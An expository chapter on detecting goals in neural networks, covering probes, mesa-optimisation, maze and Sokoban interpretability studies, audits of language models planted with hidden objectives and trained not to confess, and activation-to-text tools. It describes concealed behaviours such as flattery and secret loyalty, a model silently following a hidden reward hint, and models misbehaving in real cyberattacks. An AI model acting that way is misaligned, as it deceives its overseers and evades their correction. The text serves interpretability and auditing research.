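The table agent in the corridor receives the lamp's position as an input, though it always steps right. If a neural network did the same job, its early layers could still carry the lamp's position, and a researcher could read it there. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

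A probe can also find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI research has the same problem, since probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. If a probe reads the lamp's position equally well from an untrained network, for example, its success is not evidence about what training did.

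Even when an edit redirects behaviour, it may have changed a belief rather than a goal. Suppose the planner stands in cell 3, with the lamp in cell 5 and the plate in cell 1. It stores a map of where things are, and a score of 1 for reaching the lamp and 0 for anything else. An experimenter could send it left by changing the map to show the lamp in cell 1, or by changing the scores so that only the plate is worth 1. The first edit gives the agent a false belief, and the second gives it a new goal. The experimenter can tell these apart by leaving the edit in place and moving the real plate to cell 5. An agent with the new goal will go right, but one with the false belief will still go left.

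### Mesa-optimisation

The planner is a simple case of what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Training searches possible weights for ones that score well on the specified objective, which they call the base objective. Sometimes the resulting network also searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective is called the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, not one that a programmer wrote.

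Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of alignment into outer alignment, which means getting the base objective to match what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. They call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the base objective only on the training data.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, which is roughly what an observer would recover from perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Everything has a behavioural objective, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective. A bottle cap's behavioural objective, for example, may be no more than to behave like a bottle cap.

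A network can behave purposefully without any search. The corridor agent that compares its position with the lamp's will follow the lamp wherever it goes. In a room with a wall between it and the lamp, the same agent will push against the wall, while a planner will look for a way round. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimisers to pursue their objectives more consistently in unfamiliar situations, because these systems compute each action from the objective. They concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

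The clearest examples of planning networks in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) were ones in which engineers had built in the search. One was TreeQN, a Q-learning agent that searches a tree of future situations when estimating the value of an action. The paper could only suggest that an ordinary network might learn to do something similar.

### The maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese that the agent had to reach was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

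The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable from distances in the maze. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model given only three distances from each maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps. If only the length of the walk affected the agent, straight-line distance would make no difference, so cheese that appeared nearby seems to have attracted it.

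They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of the channels, high values appeared where the cheese was. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry other information.

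In the best-known result, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 without retraining the agent. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured success by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the target, so that long paths didn't automatically score worse. In small mazes, editing channel 55 scored 0.647 and editing all 11 channels scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track cheese in ways they didn't find.

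Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, which are active in different situations. It could instead have one goal that gives some weight to the cheese and some to the corner, since such a goal could produce the same choices. A further experiment favours separate influences. They took the network's activations in a maze with cheese, subtracted its activations in the same maze without cheese, and then subtracted the resulting vector from the activations as the agent ran. This made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and applying both changes together produced both effects. Oddly, adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

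The cheese edits look more like changes to the network's representation of where the cheese is than to its attraction to cheese, which may have stayed the same. Channel 55 represents the cheese's location, and Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The part of the network that makes it go toward cheese rather than away from it is probably in the later layers that read those channels, and nobody edited that part.

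### Plans in Sokoban

The maze study showed that a network can represent its target, but not that the network plans how to reach it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries information from one move to the next, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It has no built-in search or explicit model of the game.

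Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. A probe's input for a square was only the 32 activations in one layer that correspond to it.

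These probes did far better than probes that saw the same part of the actual board, which helps rule out the possibility that the probes were solving the puzzle themselves instead of reading the agent's plan. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that was blocked for a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five moves before starting, the plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

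To test whether the plans caused the moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction where the long route begins. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. These are the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

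| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, untrained probe | Route of a box | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. Pushing the network hard enough in almost any direction can evidently divert it from the short route, so 56.2% is less impressive than it would have looked without the control. The results for the third layer, however, are hard to explain unless the agent uses these representations to decide where to go.

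The timing in training is also consistent with this. Bush and colleagues examined a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. Only once the probes could read its plans well was the agent reliably able to solve more levels when given time to wait. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man, but whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments is still open.

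This is much closer to mesa-optimisation than anything in the maze study, and engineers did not build in the search. But one part of the definition remains unproven, because nobody has yet found the standard this network uses to choose between plans, or changed that standard so that the agent takes boxes somewhere else. After every successful edit, the agent still put all the boxes on the targets, but by a worse route.

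### Auditing models with planted aims

Language models are harder to study this way, because there is no board on which to draw a plan and see whether it makes sense. Researchers can instead train a model to have a hidden objective and test whether auditors who don't know the objective can find it, as Samuel Marks and others did in 2025. Some of the methods they used don't involve looking inside the network. An auditor can have the model write the *user's* next message instead of its own reply, or remove the chat format and let the model continue plain text. A model that has learned not to reveal something when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

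Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned this into a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the planted behaviour was right.

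The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Neither method needed access to the activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped a little with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference to models that had learned from conversations, and often lowered success after the stronger training. One tool that pushed the activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

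The investigator was partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes barely used a tool, or had useful evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools. A more basic limit is that the test counts a behaviour as found once the investigator describes it. A model that flatters everyone may have a goal of pleasing people or only a habit of praise, and the test would count the flattery as found in either case.

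### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that explains activations in text people can read. It consists of two copies of a model trained together. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation. When agents investigated the model that Marks and others had built, those with this tool found the root cause of its misalignment more effectively than those without it. They could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned, which earlier auditing agents had needed.

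The tool also allows causal tests. In one, the prompt asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewards even ones. The model almost always answers with an even number and never mentions the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text describing the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned the edited text back into an activation. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made it give odd numbers much more often, and worked better than adding a random vector.

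So a representation of what earns reward was guiding the model's answer, although the model never wrote about it. Like the edit to channel 55, though, this intervention probably changed a belief rather than a goal. The model may have reward as its goal, or it may treat the line of code as a sign of what the developer wants. Its behaviour on this prompt was also brittle, so the result may not apply widely.

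The text is often wrong in its details because the training rewards a good reconstruction rather than a true description. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that claims that recur across several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading. Nobody can check claims about the model's goals this way, so the researchers look for independent evidence, such as the effect of an edit.

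### How far the methods reach

The field has become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how they interact. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

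One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing out their steps. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's monitors now make some use of tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

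Cammarata is more hopeful about the original project. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of them did. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, searching for goals will become easier, but the maze network suggests it won't become automatic. Researchers could identify its cheese channels by eye, yet it was still unclear whether editing them changed what the agent wanted or only what it believed.

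### Does a goal belong to a part?

Someone might object to searching for goals inside a network because goals belong to a system in its situation, not to any part of it. A value of +5.5 in channel 55 means "cheese here" only because later layers respond to it in a certain way. Whether the maze agent went for the cheese also depended on how near the cheese was, and without the line about reward, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number as asked.

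The objection is right that a goal belongs to the whole system rather than to the part that represents it. A thermostat's dial represents a temperature, guides the heating towards it, and redirects the heating when someone turns it, so it meets all three conditions for an internal goal. But keeping the room warm takes the whole heating system, including the boiler, and a house with walls. Hubinger and colleagues similarly use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a network that runs a certain kind of algorithm, not a little agent inside the network. The dial is still useful for predicting how warm the room will be tomorrow.

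The objection has more force against negative results. The corridor agent that compares positions has no separate goal state. Its activations include the lamp's position, but it goes towards the lamp because of how its weights use that position. A researcher who looked for a separate goal state would find none, and would be wrong to conclude that the agent isn't directed at anything.

The state that represents a system's goal may be stored outside the network. Suppose a language model works on a project for weeks and begins each session by reading its aim from a file of notes. The file represents an outcome and guides what the model does, and editing it redirects the model. Between sessions, a search of the network's weights would find no trace of that aim.
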